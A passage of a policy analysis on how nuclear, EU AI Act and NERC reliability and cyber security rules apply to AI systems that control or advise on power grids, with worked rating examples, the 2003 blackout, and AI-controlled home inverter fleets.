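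The UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation argued that goal-setting rules accommodate new technology better than detailed ones, which take time to update. This is plausible for applications where people or other equipment can catch the AI's mistakes. But for reactor protection, the freedom to choose a method doesn't help much if no available method produces the required evidence.

International guidance is at a similar stage. ONR lists the International Atomic Energy Agency's (IAEA) *Considerations for Deploying Artificial Intelligence Applications in the Nuclear Power Industry* as a broad introduction covering data, maintenance and how people work with AI. As of April 2026, the agency was still preparing another document on safety and security. *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry* (Nuclear News, 2026) reports that the OECD NEA released the results of an exercise on real-time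 plant monitoring that month. Participants used a mock safety case, as ONR had done, and the AI's role was again to observe the plant.

### Critical infrastructure under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 places extra duties on uses of AI that it classes as high-risk. These include AI systems intended as safety components in the supply of electricity, gas, heating or water. The duties were due to take effect in August 2026, but the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027.

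The provider of such a system must manage its risks, control the quality of its training data, document the design, and make human oversight possible. The system must also be suitably accurate, robust and secure. Before putting it on the market, the provider carries out a conformity assessment to check that it meets these requirements. For critical infrastructure, the provider does this without an outside body.

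This part of the Act covers power grids, but is less clear about which grid software counts as a safety component. The Act's preamble describes these components as systems that directly protect infrastructure or people but are not needed for the infrastructure to function. An AI that monitors a substation for fire fits this description. Case D, the AI agent that dispatches generators, may not, because a grid cannot function without dispatch. But the Act's formal definition also includes components whose failure endangers people or property, so a regulator has good grounds to include Case D.

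It is less clear whether the Act covers nuclear plants. They supply electricity, and the high-risk list does not exclude them. But the Act takes its definition of critical infrastructure from a 2022 directive on the resilience of essential services, and the preamble to that directive leaves the nuclear parts of a power plant to nuclear law. The Act might therefore apply to an AI safety component in the switchyard of a French plant but not to Case A. If it did apply to Case A, the company would still need to satisfy the French nuclear regulator, which would probably be much harder than complying with the Act. The Act does not apply to plants in Britain.

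### How the three barriers affect AI

The British cap limits how much credit a safety case can give to AI, so it has no effect if the safety case gives no credit to the adviser in Case C, even if operators come to rely on the advice. ONR partly covers this gap through cyber security, where it expects companies to identify systems whose information can influence operator actions needed for safety.

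A diversity rule is more useful when nobody can measure how often the model fails. Under such a rule, regulators can approve a model they don't fully understand if the company shows that the backup is good enough and independent of the model.

Conformity assessment is probably the easiest of the three for an AI developer to pass. The AI Act sets no maximum failure rate for these systems and does not require a backup that works without AI. Since the provider judges its own system, a weak assessment might go unnoticed until a regulator investigates or something goes wrong. But the Act can apply to grid software such as Case D, which the nuclear rules do not cover.

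## Deciding which grid computers fall under the NERC security rules

The EU's AI Act might cover Case D, the AI agent that dispatches generators. In North America, the main security rules for the agent's computers are NERC's Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards. Each company rates its own systems by how much harm they could do to the grid, and the rating determines which security measures it must take. NERC doesn't approve software in advance.

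### Finding and rating the systems

The CIP-002 standard sets out how to decide which grid computers fall under the security rules. FERC approved a new version, NERC's *CIP-002-8*, in March 2026, and companies will probably have to follow it from mid-2028. According to FERC's *Order Approving Reliability Standard CIP-002-8* (2026), the new version revises the definition of a control centre and introduces a points system for transmission control centres. The thresholds for generation stay the same.

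A company starts with its sites, including control centres, substations, power plants and the equipment it would use to restart the grid after a blackout. At each site it looks for computers that meet the definition FERC quoted in the Federal Register (2013), which covers a device that would have an adverse effect on the grid within 15 minutes "if rendered unavailable, degraded, or misused". The 15 minutes start when the device acts wrongly or fails to act, even if an intruder broke in months earlier. The company groups these devices into BES Cyber Systems and rates each system.

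The 15-minute test depends on how soon an error could affect the grid, not on how much harm it could eventually cause. A program that sends generators new output targets every five minutes meets the test because a wrong target could upset the balance between supply and demand almost at once. A program that plans next month's maintenance does not, even though a bad plan could leave a region short of power.

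Software that only gives advice is harder to classify. Tom Alrich, a consultant who writes about the CIP standards, argues in *Why not let AI operate the power grid?* (2026) that the standards don't apply to a language model that only advises an authorised person, because the model itself has no effect on the grid within 15 minutes. This is reasonable if the dispatcher has time to check the advice, but less convincing if dispatchers routinely act on it within a minute or two. Alrich also describes the covered systems as those that monitor or control the grid, which would seem to include control-room displays, even though they too affect the grid only through people.

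If advisory software has a working login to the dispatch system, the company can't leave it unrated just by instructing it never to send commands. An intruder could use the same login, and the word "misused" covers that case.

The main thresholds are:

| Rating | Systems at or associated with |
|---|---|
| High | The control centre of a reliability coordinator, which oversees the grid across a wide area |
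| High | A balancing authority's control centre for at least 3,000 MW of generation in one interconnection |
| High | A control centre that operates a plant of at least 1,500 MW, or transmission equipment at 500 kilovolts or more |
| Medium | A plant of at least 1,500 MW at one location, but only systems that could affect 1,500 MW or more within 15 minutes |
| Medium | A control centre for at least 1,500 MW of generation in one interconnection, if it isn't already high |
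| Medium | A transmission control centre whose lines score more than 6,000 points, if it isn't already high |
| Medium | Automatic load shedding (cutting off customers to save the grid) of at least 300 MW under common control |
| Low | Other control centres, substations, power plants and restoration equipment that the standard covers |

Under the points system, a line between 300 and 499 kilovolts counts for 1,300 points. A control centre that operates five such lines would score 6,500 and rate at least medium, unless an exclusion for local networks applied.

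The company must review its ratings at least every 15 calendar months, and a senior manager or delegate must approve them. It must list the sites that contain low-impact systems but not the systems themselves, so a low-impact AI program might not appear on any list. Nuclear plant systems under an NRC cyber security plan are exempt, so Cases A and B stay under the NRC's rules.

### Rating Case D

The rating for Case D depends on who uses it and how much generation the control centre handles. The examples below assume that planners have not designated any of the plants as critical for other reasons.

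| Control centre using Case D | Rating |
|---|---|
| Balancing authority with 20,000 MW | High |
| Balancing authority with 2,000 MW | Medium |
| Balancing authority with 1,000 MW | Low |
| Generation company with ten 200 MW plants in one interconnection | Medium |
| Generation company with one 1,600 MW plant and one 100 MW plant | High |
| Generation company with 1,200 MW in the Eastern Interconnection and 800 MW in Texas | Low |

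The company with the 1,600 MW plant gets a higher rating than the one with ten small plants, even though it controls less power, because its plant meets the 1,500 MW threshold by itself. The company with plants in two interconnections has 2,000 MW in total but doesn't reach the threshold in either one.

Combining control tasks in one system can raise its impact rating. Suppose a power plant has three 600 MW units with separate controllers. Each controller affects only 600 MW, so all three are low impact. If the plant replaces the three controllers with one AI controller, that controller affects 1,800 MW and is medium impact.

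The ratings don't account for the same software running at different companies. If six companies each used the same dispatch agent to control 1,400 MW, all six systems could be rated low impact, even though a shared defect could disturb 8,400 MW. CIP-002 doesn't require anyone to assess common-cause failures of this kind.

### What each rating requires

The other CIP standards contain the security measures. *CIP Low Impact from the Ground Up 2025 Workshop Presentations* (2025), from ReliabilityFirst, one of the regional bodies that enforce the standards, lists separate standards for staff, electronic perimeters, physical security and other subjects. Low-impact systems have fewer rules, mostly in CIP-003.

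| Subject | High and medium impact | Low impact |
|---|---|---|
| People (CIP-004) | Training, background checks and a demonstrated need for access | General security awareness |
| Network boundary (CIP-005) | An electronic perimeter with controlled entry points and protection for remote access | Limits on network access, including suppliers' remote access |
| Patching and accounts (CIP-007) | Assess security patches, deal with known weaknesses and control logins | No general patching duty |
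| Changes (CIP-010) | Authorise changes and check their effect on security | No equivalent duty |
| Suppliers (CIP-013) | Manage security risks when buying equipment, software and services | No general purchasing plan |
| Internal monitoring (CIP-015) | Look for signs of an intruder inside the perimeter | No equivalent duty |

A medium-impact system that nobody can reach from an outside network is exempt from several of these measures. For example, the company doesn't have to carry out the background checks in CIP-004, though it must still give its staff regular security reminders.

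The newest requirement is internal monitoring, because perimeter defences may miss an intruder who has already got through. MRO's *CMEP Track Day 1* (2026), from another regional enforcement body, explains that FERC approved the first version in June 2025 and ordered NERC to extend it to access control systems outside the perimeter. According to NERC's *Board of Trustees Annual Meeting* (2026), the extended version was up for adoption at the June 2026 meeting. NERC was also drafting requirements that affect supply chain risk management, according to its May 2026 presentation (NERC, 2026).

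In Case D, these rules would affect where the agent runs and which systems it can reach. At a high-impact control centre, the company would have to put the agent inside the electronic perimeter, control its network connections, keep its supporting software up to date, and manage the risk that the supplier delivers a compromised product.

### Access and configuration, not decisions

None of this limits what the agent may decide. Suppose two dispatch agents run on identical servers in the same control centre. One can change generation by at most 50 MW at a time, and the other by up to 2,000 MW. The same CIP requirements apply to both, although the second could do far more damage with one bad decision.

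The wording of the standards mostly supports this reading. The stated purpose of CIP-002 is to protect systems in proportion to the harm their "loss, compromise, or misuse" could cause. CIP-004 is meant to reduce the risk that people with access compromise the systems and cause the grid to malfunction. Neither sets a maximum error rate for software or requires a backup that works by different means.

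The rating rules take automation into account in one place. A system that sheds 300 MW or more of load "without human operator initiation" counts as medium impact. That is a fifth of the usual threshold for generation. But the rating only determines how securely the company must protect the system, not when the software may cut off customers.

Change control comes closer to regulating how the software behaves. If the supplier in Case D delivers a newly trained model, the company must treat the update as a change to a protected system and confirm that someone authorised it and that security controls still work. A new model could pass these checks and still dispatch generators worse than the one it replaced.

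Access rules can still limit an agent indirectly. A company could give the agent in Case D an account that can send generation targets but can't open circuit breakers, so the agent couldn't disconnect a line directly. CIP-004 requires the company to check at least every 15 calendar months that accounts have only the privileges they need. But the company decides what is necessary, so it could also justify giving the agent broad powers.

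So an agent could follow every CIP rule and still make a dangerous mistake. Other NERC standards, including those on operator certification, cover how people run the grid.

### Whether an AI agent can be an authorised user

CIP-004 fits AI agents least well because its personnel checks are for people. NERC's *CIP-004-7* applies most of these checks to high-impact systems and to medium-impact systems that people can reach from outside networks. Before giving someone electronic access, the company must provide security training, confirm the person's identity and check seven years of criminal history in every place where the person lived for at least six consecutive months.

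The company must also authorise access according to need and verify every quarter that each individual with access has an authorisation record. If it dismisses someone, it must remove that person's remote access within 24 hours. The approved successor, NERC's *CIP-004-8*, also refers to "personnel".

An AI agent has no criminal record or former addresses to check. The standard lets a company complete as much of the history check as possible and document why it couldn't finish, but this provision appears to be meant for people with incomplete records. An auditor would probably not accept it as grounds for authorising a program like Case D as if it were an employee.

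The company could instead treat the agent as part of the BES Cyber System. Conventional dispatch software already sends commands to generators without the criminal history checks that apply to people. The people who install and maintain the agent would need authorisation, including any of the supplier's engineers with access to the live system. The company would apply the technical standards to the agent itself and review its account privileges along with those of other accounts.

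This reading works well for an agent with a fixed connection to one dispatch system. It works less well for an agent that logs in to several systems, chooses its own tools and takes on new tasks as an employee might. Calling that agent a component would satisfy the wording of CIP-004 but ignore the main reason for vetting users, which is to decide whether to trust them with access.

Alrich reports that several well-known people in grid security, whom he doesn't name, discussed expanding the standards to allow AI, and suggested something like treating agents as people who had passed the checks and training. He strongly opposes this, arguing that nobody can determine in advance whether a language model might invent an emergency and disconnect a line, and that a supplier that finds a fault can't be sure of fixing it permanently.

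His demand for complete certainty is too strict, because human dispatchers and conventional equipment also fail. The argument about repairs is stronger, because a retrained model is much harder to check than a corrected line of ordinary code.

Alrich, in *AI and critical infrastructure*, wants deterministic devices, like electronic relays, to keep making these decisions. Determinism alone is not enough, because a frozen neural network can be deterministic and still respond unpredictably to an unfamiliar situation.

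NERC could authorise agents without treating them as people. It could require a named person to take responsibility for each agent, tests before the agent gets access, a list of permitted commands and a way to disconnect it immediately. Agents would need different rules partly because the existing ones allow 24 hours to remove access, and an agent that sends a command every five minutes would send 288 in that time.

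For now, CIP-004 doesn't clearly prohibit Case D, but it provides no suitable way to approve the agent as a user. Treating the agent as software is easier to defend, provided that authorised people manage it and it doesn't use one of their logins. If the agent used a dispatcher's account, the records would show that an authorised person had access, even though the agent was using the account.

### Virtual machines and exceptions

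FERC issued two other orders on the CIP standards on 19 March 2026, the day it approved CIP-002-8. All three appeared in the Federal Register on 24 March. In Order No. 919, FERC (2026) approved 11 revised standards, four new definitions and 18 revised definitions to accommodate virtualisation, which uses software to create several virtual computers on the same physical hardware. The revisions broaden rules that suited fixed machines and a single network perimeter, and allow for programs that move between servers.

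The change could make it easier to run Case D on a company's own servers. A company might run the agent in a virtual machine separate from the main dispatch program. It might also run a backup copy without buying another physical computer, though that copy would not provide diversity.

FERC was more concerned about exceptions. Under the older standards, a company that couldn't meet certain requirements had to apply for approval and propose other protection. NERC replaced this process with the phrase "per system capability", which lets a company decide for itself that a system can't perform a required action. The old exception appeared in nine requirements, and NERC added the new phrase to six more.

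NERC's example is a "black box" device with few settings the user can change. A supplier might sell an AI dispatch product as a black box too, so the exception could matter for Case D. The company would still have to document the limitation and protect the system in another way. But without further oversight, regulators would learn of many exceptions only during an audit.

FERC accepted the simpler process but ordered NERC to set clear criteria, to make companies report the exceptions they use, and to send FERC an annual summary. FERC did not restore the requirement for advance approval, so a company that wrongly decides its AI product can't support a security control may use the exception before anyone at NERC examines the decision.

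Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Approves Virtualization CIP Reliability Standards and Definitions* (2026) gives 1 April 2028 as the revised standards' effective date. But under the formula in FERC's order, the date would be 1 July 2028, the first day of the first quarter that begins at least 24 months after 26 May 2026. Companies can adopt the standards early, starting six months after 26 May 2026.

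### Stronger rules for low-impact systems

In Order No. 918, FERC (2026) approved CIP-003-11, which strengthens the rules for low-impact systems, the category that includes most BES Cyber Systems. Compromising one of these systems may do little damage, but an attacker could disrupt many at once or use one to reach a more important system.

For systems reachable from outside networks, the standard adds requirements for companies to authenticate remote users, protect passwords and other login information in transit, and detect malicious communications. Existing rules, which took effect on 1 April 2026 according to Morgan Lewis' *FERC Approves Vendor-Focused Cybersecurity Protections for Low-Impact Systems* (2023), already required some of this for suppliers' remote access. The new detection rule also covers other traffic.

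About 1,673 US organisations would have to comply. FERC estimated that the paperwork would cost each of them $14,938 over three years. It expected small organisations to spend about $19,000 more on other one-time costs.

Two individual commenters, Tammer Haddad and Michael Ravnitzky, thought the rule was too weak. Haddad argued that it would let companies detect an attack without making them respond, and Ravnitzky wanted response deadlines and stronger barriers between systems. FERC replied that companies must already have incident response plans and that NERC was considering further measures. The commenters' concern about speed was reasonable, because a plan without a deadline may not stop an attack before it spreads.

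The new protections would help a small control centre keep intruders away from Case D, but they wouldn't necessarily detect the agent's own mistakes, because a disastrous dispatch command from an authenticated agent could look like ordinary traffic.

### Running grid software in the cloud

Large control centres still face a serious obstacle to using a model that runs in another company's data centre. Alrich wrote in *Waist deep in the Big Muddy* (January 2026) that larger utilities and power producers could not put systems that monitor or operate the grid in the cloud without risking violations of many CIP requirements. FERC's virtualisation order didn't resolve this. The equipment maker GE Vernova asked FERC to address cloud services, but FERC considered the issue outside the scope of that proceeding.

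CIP-004 requires companies to verify that contractors and suppliers with access have had suitable background checks. A cloud provider may have many employees who can reach its servers, and a utility may not control how the provider vets them. The utility would also find it difficult to document every change to equipment that the provider manages for many customers.

Mejia's *Grid Transformation* identifies CIP-011 and CIP-004 as the standards that apply when companies store protected information about BES Cyber Systems in the cloud. Cloud-based advisory software might need the protections in these standards if staff gave it such information, for example to diagnose a fault, even if it had no connection to the grid's controls.

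NERC is working on standards for cloud services. Morgan Lewis' *Rethinking CIP Compliance for Cloud and Emerging Technologies* (2026) describes a proposed "100-series" of standards that would exist alongside the current ones and allow more flexible arrangements with outside providers. The project was still at an early stage in August 2026, when an informal comment period closed (Coyne, *Standards Update*, 2026).

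The drafters have to decide how to obtain assurance from cloud providers. In July 2025, *Will NERC have to audit the CSPs?* called the requirements for these providers one of the biggest issues and estimated that the necessary changes were at least four to five years away, which would put FERC approval in 2029 or 2030 at the earliest. A large control centre that wanted Case D sooner would have a much clearer path with a model it could run on its own servers.

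### Audits and penalties

NERC and its regional bodies enforce the standards mainly through audits, spot checks and companies' own reports. Companies generally must keep evidence for three years. Barber notes in *Access Management* that NERC made access management a focus of its compliance monitoring for 2026. A company using Case D should therefore expect auditors to ask who authorised the agent's access and who can change its privileges.

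The Federal Power Act allows penalties of more than $1 million for each day a violation continues, although the amount depends on the circumstances. NERC assigns a high risk factor to the requirement to identify and rate systems. It also grades the severity of each violation, partly by counting the systems a company missed or rated too low. A company with 100 or fewer high- and medium-impact systems gets the lowest severity level if it missed or underrated five or fewer. Underrating one dispatch agent at such a company would be a violation at that level, even if the agent controlled 10,000 MW.

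## Who may give orders on the grid, and what may act automatically

NERC's operating standards come closer than its security rules to governing what a dispatch agent decides. They determine who may give orders, who must obey them and who must be on duty. They also let some equipment act before anyone gives an order.

### Orders and the duty to obey

Transmission operators run the lines and substations in their areas. They share real-time control of the grid with balancing authorities, and reliability coordinators oversee both.

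NERC's *Transmission Operations* standard (TOP-001-6) requires each transmission operator and balancing authority to keep its area reliable "via its own actions or by issuing Operating Instructions". Generation companies must comply with instructions from either. Reliability coordinators have similar authority over all of them under another standard, IRO-001-4. A company may refuse only if it physically cannot carry out the instruction, or if doing so would violate safety, equipment, regulatory or statutory requirements.

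This duty applies every day. NERC's *Reliability Coordination* (2014), a draft of IRO-001-4, quotes FERC's view that such orders should be mandatory "at all times, and not just during emergencies".

Suppose a transmission operator tells a generation company to cut a plant from 500 MW to 300 MW because a line is close to its limit. The company may refuse if running at 300 MW would damage the plant, but not because 500 MW is more profitable. If the company uses Case D, the AI agent that dispatches generators, the agent has to carry out the order even when it calculates that a different output would be better.

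It is less clear whether the agent could give such an order. *Communications*, an operating guide from the utility Snohomish PUD, quotes NERC's definition of an operating instruction as "a command by operating personnel" to change or preserve the state of grid equipment. Discussing options does not count, so an agent that only suggests actions to a dispatcher isn't issuing instructions. But if the agent sent a command to another company on its own, that company could argue that TOP-001 did not oblige it to obey because no operating personnel had issued the command. Generators often follow routine dispatch signals under contracts or market rules, so this doubt would matter most in an emergency.

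A separate standard, COM-002-4, covers spoken instructions. According to FERC's *Communications Reliability Standards*, it requires companies to adopt communication protocols, train staff in them, assess them every year and use three-part communication, in which one person gives an instruction, the other repeats it, and the first confirms or corrects the repetition. This catches misheard instructions but doesn't check whether the instruction itself is sound. NERC's *Operating Personnel Communications Protocols* applies its emergency requirement to "oral two-party, person-to-person" instructions. An AI that telephoned a power plant would therefore fall outside the wording, as electronic commands already do.

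### Certified operators

NERC's *Operating Personnel Credentials* (PER-003-2) requires reliability coordinators, transmission operators and balancing authorities to staff their real-time operating positions with people who hold a valid NERC certificate. For a balancing authority, the certificate covers emergencies, system operations, scheduled exchanges with neighbours, and balancing supply and demand.

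People without a certificate may do the work only under the direct supervision of a certified operator at the same position, who keeps "ultimate responsibility" for it. The drafters had trainees in mind. Responding to comments on an early draft, NERC (2010) explained that no trainee should be left in control of the grid. The footnote proposed at the time covered people "learning or observing" the job, but the current one covers anyone "performing any reliability-related task".

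The footnote refers to "personnel", so it doesn't directly cover an AI agent. But to show compliance, a company needs a list of its positions, copies of its operators' certificates and work schedules showing who was on duty. It could not produce these for a control centre run only by software. NERC assigns its highest severity level to any failure to staff a position with a certified operator. Giving an agent too low a security rating may be assigned only the lowest level.

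AESO's *Operating Personnel Credentials*, the version of the requirement for Alberta, Canada, will take effect in July 2029 and still requires certified operators.

PER-003 does not apply to generation companies. A company that owns ten power plants could dispatch them from a central office without a NERC-certified operator, but it would still have to obey instructions from organisations that employ one.

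### Equipment that acts by itself

Some events on a grid are too fast for a person, and others need adjustments too frequent for anyone to make by hand. Four kinds of equipment act automatically:

| Equipment | What triggers it | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Protective relays | A fault, such as a short circuit | Open nearby circuit breakers within a fraction of a second |
| Automatic generation control | An imbalance in the area's power | Adjusts generators every few seconds |
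| Under-frequency load shedding | Frequency below a preset level | Disconnects blocks of customers |
| Remedial action schemes | A specified event or condition, such as the loss of a particular line | Trip generators, disconnect customers or reconfigure the network |

Engineers coordinate protective relays to act in a set order. The relay closest to a fault normally acts first, and others act after a delay if it fails.

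Automatic generation control is the closest precedent for Case D because it sends commands to generators without anyone approving each command. Suppose an area is exporting 50 MW less than it agreed to and must supply another 20 MW as its share of correcting a low frequency. The software calculates a shortfall of 70 MW and divides the increase among the area's generators. People chose the formula and the generators' limits, so this counts as automation, or Level 0, on the NRC's scale.

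Under-frequency load shedding is a last resort. Suppose a storm cuts off an area that uses 10,000 MW but generates only 9,000 MW. The frequency falls within seconds. Relays might disconnect 500 MW of customers at 59.5 cycles a second and another 500 MW at 59.3, which would restore the balance. If each relay measures the frequency itself, an error in a central dispatch program can't stop it from acting.

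These relays back up Case D much as the reactor protection system backs up the AI feedwater controller in Case B. They are a less satisfactory backup, though, because they are designed to limit a blackout by causing a smaller one.

### Reviewing a remedial action scheme

Remedial action schemes get the closest review of the four. FERC approved the present standard, PRC-012-2, in September 2017. In an example from NERC's *Remedial Action Schemes* (2023), two lines connect a group of generators to customers. The generators produce 1,000 MW and each line can carry 600 MW, so losing one line would overload the other. The scheme detects the loss and immediately trips at least 400 MW of generation.

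The owner can't put such a scheme into service on its own authority. The standard sets out these steps:

1. The owner sends the reliability coordinator the design, the conditions that trigger the scheme, the actions it takes and the supporting studies.
2. The coordinator reviews them against a checklist within four months, unless the two agree on another schedule.
3. The owner resolves every reliability problem the coordinator finds, and only then gets approval.
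4. A planning coordinator, which studies the area's future needs, re-evaluates the scheme at least every five years.
5. After the scheme operates, or fails to operate when it should have, the owner analyses what happened within 120 days, unless it agrees on another schedule with the coordinator.
6. If anyone finds a deficiency, the owner submits a plan to correct it within six months and then carries it out.
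7. The owner tests the scheme at least every six years, or every 12 if the coordinator has designated it "limited impact".

A limited-impact scheme is one that could not cause or contribute to a cascade or similar instability, even if it fails or acts by mistake. Any other scheme must pass two further tests.

The first test assumes that one component fails when the scheme needs to act. The grid must still meet the performance requirements for the event the scheme was built to handle. Owners often meet this test by duplicating components, but they can also arrange to trip more than they need. In the example, the scheme could trip three 200 MW generators through separate equipment. If one failed to trip, the other two would still remove the necessary 400 MW.

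In the second test, one faulty component makes the scheme act when nothing is wrong. The grid must remain stable without cascading outages, and its equipment and voltages must stay within limits. The owner would have to show that the grid could tolerate losing all 600 MW unnecessarily, or add a safeguard such as voting between detectors.

The NRC's diversity policy also covers both kinds of mistake, but it assumes that one software defect can affect every redundant channel. PRC-012 doesn't require the owner to make that assumption. Two identical controllers running the same program could pass the first test because either can do the job if the other breaks, but a defect in the program could disable both. NERC lets the reliability coordinator decide what counts as a component, so a cautious coordinator could treat the shared program as a component, while another might not.

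One can reasonably argue that backup requirements should be looser for the grid than for nuclear plants. A plant can safely handle a needless reactor trip, but a second scheme that could disconnect generators or customers might itself start a disturbance. That is a reason to be cautious about adding backups, but schemes that run identical software still aren't independent of each other.

A learned model would be particularly hard to get through the review. The coordinator has to check that the scheme's logic connects the right actions to the right conditions, which is difficult when the logic consists of trained weights. Changing the logic also requires a new review, unless the change only corrects an existing error. Retraining would be hard to justify under that exception because it can change other behaviour too. An owner that retrained its model every month could therefore have several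 versions waiting for approval at once.

### The blackout of August 2003

The blackout that spread from Ohio in 2003 shows that a control centre can lose track of the grid while its staff think everything is normal. The blackout affected about 50 million people and 61,800 MW of demand, according to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004). Estimates of its cost in the United States range from $4 billion to $10 billion.

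FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility, relied on software to alert its operators when a line tripped or a measurement passed its limit. That afternoon, the alarm program stalled while processing an event.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 14:14 | The alarms stop, and the operators don't realise it |
| 14:41 | The main server fails, and the stalled alarm program moves to the backup server |
| 14:54 | The backup server fails |
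| 15:05 | A high-voltage line hits a tree and trips at 44% of its rated load |
| 15:08 | Computer staff restart the main server and think they have fixed it, but the alarms stay frozen |
| 15:32 | A second line hits a tree and trips, at 88% of its rated load |
| 15:41 | A third line does the same at 93% |
| 15:42 | A control-room operator tells the computer staff that the alarms aren't working |
| 16:05 | A fourth major line trips, and the failure spreads across the region within minutes |

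The backup server took over the alarm program in its stalled state, so it failed for the same reason as the original. The system had no separate alarm to report that the alarms had stopped. When the servers failed, they automatically paged the computer staff, but investigators found no evidence that the staff told the control room.

The operators did have other clues. A neighbouring utility called at 14:32 about a line that had briefly tripped, but the FirstEnergy operator dismissed the report because his own system showed nothing. Midwest ISO, the reliability coordinator, could not correct the mistake because its analysis software was not producing results when the first line failed.

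FirstEnergy also lost automatic generation control twice, for about 27 minutes in total, with no apparent effect on the blackout. For Case D, this suggests that an agent that stops may do less harm than one that keeps working from false information about the grid.

Software was only part of the cause. NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004) rejects "the alarm processor failed" as an explanation and blames the decisions and inaction of people and organisations, including those responsible for trimming the trees. That is fair, since proper trimming would probably have prevented all three line failures. But the operators could have responded to those failures if they had known about them.

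The task force's first demand was to make compliance with reliability rules mandatory, with substantial penalties. Congress did so in 2005. TOP-001 now has several requirements that bear on what went wrong:

- Transmission operators must ensure that someone or something assesses the state of their grid at least every 30 minutes. At least one assessment would have been due between the first and third line failures.
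- They must tell their reliability coordinator about unplanned outages of monitoring equipment that last 30 minutes or more, although they can only report an outage they have noticed.
- Their system operators must have the authority to approve planned outages and maintenance of monitoring and control equipment.
- Their main control centres must have redundant data links that follow different routes, and they must test the redundancy every 90 days. Different routes protect against a cut cable but not against a defect in the software at both ends.

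### Whether Case D may dispatch

None of these standards forbids an AI from dispatching generators. The answer depends on who uses it and whether a person supervises:

| User | With a human dispatcher | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Balancing authority | Allowed, if the dispatcher is certified and remains responsible | Effectively prohibited, because nobody certified is at the position |
| Generation company | Allowed | Not prohibited by PER-003, but the company must still obey instructions |

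A balancing authority would have a weak case for arguing that a task done by software has no "operating position" to staff. TOP-001 requires it to give its system operators authority over equipment outages, so it must have system operators, and the purpose of PER-003 is to put certified people in the positions that control the grid.

The standards contain much less detail on how closely the dispatcher must watch the agent. If the agent in Case D sends new targets to 100 generators every five minutes, a dispatcher would have three seconds to check each one. The dispatcher would be legally responsible for decisions that nobody could review individually. Limits on how much the agent may change each generator's output would help, because a person can review those limits in advance.

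If the balancing authority also let the agent trip generators or disconnect customers after a line failed, that function could count as a remedial action scheme and need the reliability coordinator's approval. Ordinary dispatch has no equivalent review, even though bad dispatch targets could move more power than many of these schemes.

The balancing authority would also have to plan for the agent's failure. The dispatcher would need alarms and measurements that don't pass through the agent, a way to switch it off, and conventional dispatch software ready to take over. If the backup were a second copy of the agent that took over the first one's data and unfinished work, it could fail the way FirstEnergy's backup server did.

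## Inverters, aggregators and other small resources outside the federal rules

The AI software in Case E controls 300,000 home inverters, which together have as much power as a large power station. A balancing authority's dispatcher needs a NERC certificate, and the dispatcher's computers need the protections in the CIP standards. The aggregator running Case E needs neither, because those rules cover large equipment connected at high voltage and the companies that run it.

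### What an inverter does and who can change it

Solar panels and batteries supply direct current, which an inverter converts into the alternating current the grid uses. The inverter measures the grid's voltage and frequency, adjusts its output to match them, and disconnects if they move too far from normal.

A turbine's response to a disturbance depends partly on its spinning mass. An inverter has no such mass, so its response depends mostly on its settings and its firmware, the software built into the device. A remote update can change how a home inverter behaves.

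Several companies may have access to the same inverter. The manufacturer sends firmware updates over the internet, the installer can often change settings remotely, and the aggregator tells the battery when to charge or discharge. The aggregator's commands may pass through the manufacturer's servers.

Inverters from one vendor can behave like one large plant, even though they are in separate houses, because they run the same firmware and take instructions from the same servers. A faulty update or a wrong command can affect all 300,000 at nearly the same time, whereas a broken part affects one house. This is the common-cause failure described earlier, across many more devices.

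If all the inverters in the fleet have batteries and switch from charging at full power to discharging at full power, the grid has to absorb a change of 3,000 megawatts, twice the fleet's rated output of 1,500 megawatts.

A careful manufacturer would update a few inverters first. If it updated 1% of the fleet and waited a day, a defect that appeared immediately would affect 3,000 homes and 15 megawatts. Waiting would not reveal a defect triggered only by an unusual grid condition, and after the full rollout a disturbance could produce that condition in every home at once.

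### Why home inverters escape the NERC standards

The most obvious reason small resources fall outside the federal rules is their size. Power plants have typically had to register with NERC if they had a capacity of at least 75 megavolt-amperes (MVA) and connected at 100 kilovolts or more, according to the consultancy NAES. One MVA is roughly 1 megawatt, so a 5-kilowatt inverter has about 1/15,000 of that capacity, and it connects at only a few hundred volts.

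Counting small inverters together doesn't bring them under the federal rules, because the Federal Power Act leaves local distribution to the states. When FERC approved the registration of smaller plants in June 2024, it noted that the change did not cover inverters on the local distribution system. *NERC Proposes Which Reliability Standards Will Initially Be Applicable to Non-BES IBRs*, a commentary by the law firm Steptoe, points out that this exception could exclude even a larger plant if it connects to a 69-kilovolt line that the utility treats as local distribution.

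NERC registers companies by function, such as generator operator or transmission owner, but aggregator is not one of those functions. An aggregator that does nothing else on the grid therefore has no NERC standards to follow.

NERC has known about this form of control since at least 2023, when it prepared a survey to find out how far companies outside the United States could operate American grid equipment. ReliabilityFirst's *December 2023 Monthly Compliance Update* (2023) lists aggregators' management systems among the technologies that had made such cross-border control easier. But NERC planned to send the survey to the owners and operators of generation and transmission, so aggregators would not have had to answer it.

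### Rating Case E as if it were a power plant

The CIP-002 thresholds show how much difference this makes. The table assumes that all the equipment is in one interconnection.

| Arrangement | Power controlled | Rating of the control software |
|---|---|---|
| One power plant, controlled on site | 1,500 MW | Medium |
| Control centre for ten 150 MW power plants | 1,500 MW | Medium |
| Case E with 5 kW inverters | 1,500 MW | None |
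| Case E with 10 kW inverters | 3,000 MW | None |

Case E would easily meet the 15-minute test, but it gets no rating. Home inverters aren't part of the bulk electric system, so their capacity doesn't count towards the thresholds.

A medium rating would bring security measures that make it harder for an intruder to take over the fleet or for an employee to install a new model without permission. As in Case D, the rating would not limit what the AI may decide.

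The AI could also cause trouble without an intruder. Suppose it learns to charge the batteries when electricity is cheap, and a data error gives it a price of zero. It sets every idle battery to charge at full power, which adds 1,500 megawatts of demand within seconds. A supervisor watching the total would see the jump, but the grid would have to supply the extra power until the supervisor stopped the charging.

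A limit inside each inverter on how fast its output can change would help. If the limit were half a kilowatt a minute, the whole fleet could change its output by only 150 megawatts a minute, and a supervisor who reacted in two minutes would stop the change at 300 megawatts. The aggregator would lose revenue, because the same limit would prevent the fleet from selling very fast support to the grid. Anyone who could rewrite the firmware could remove the limit, so the AI should have no access to the update system.

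### Smaller plants that now have to register

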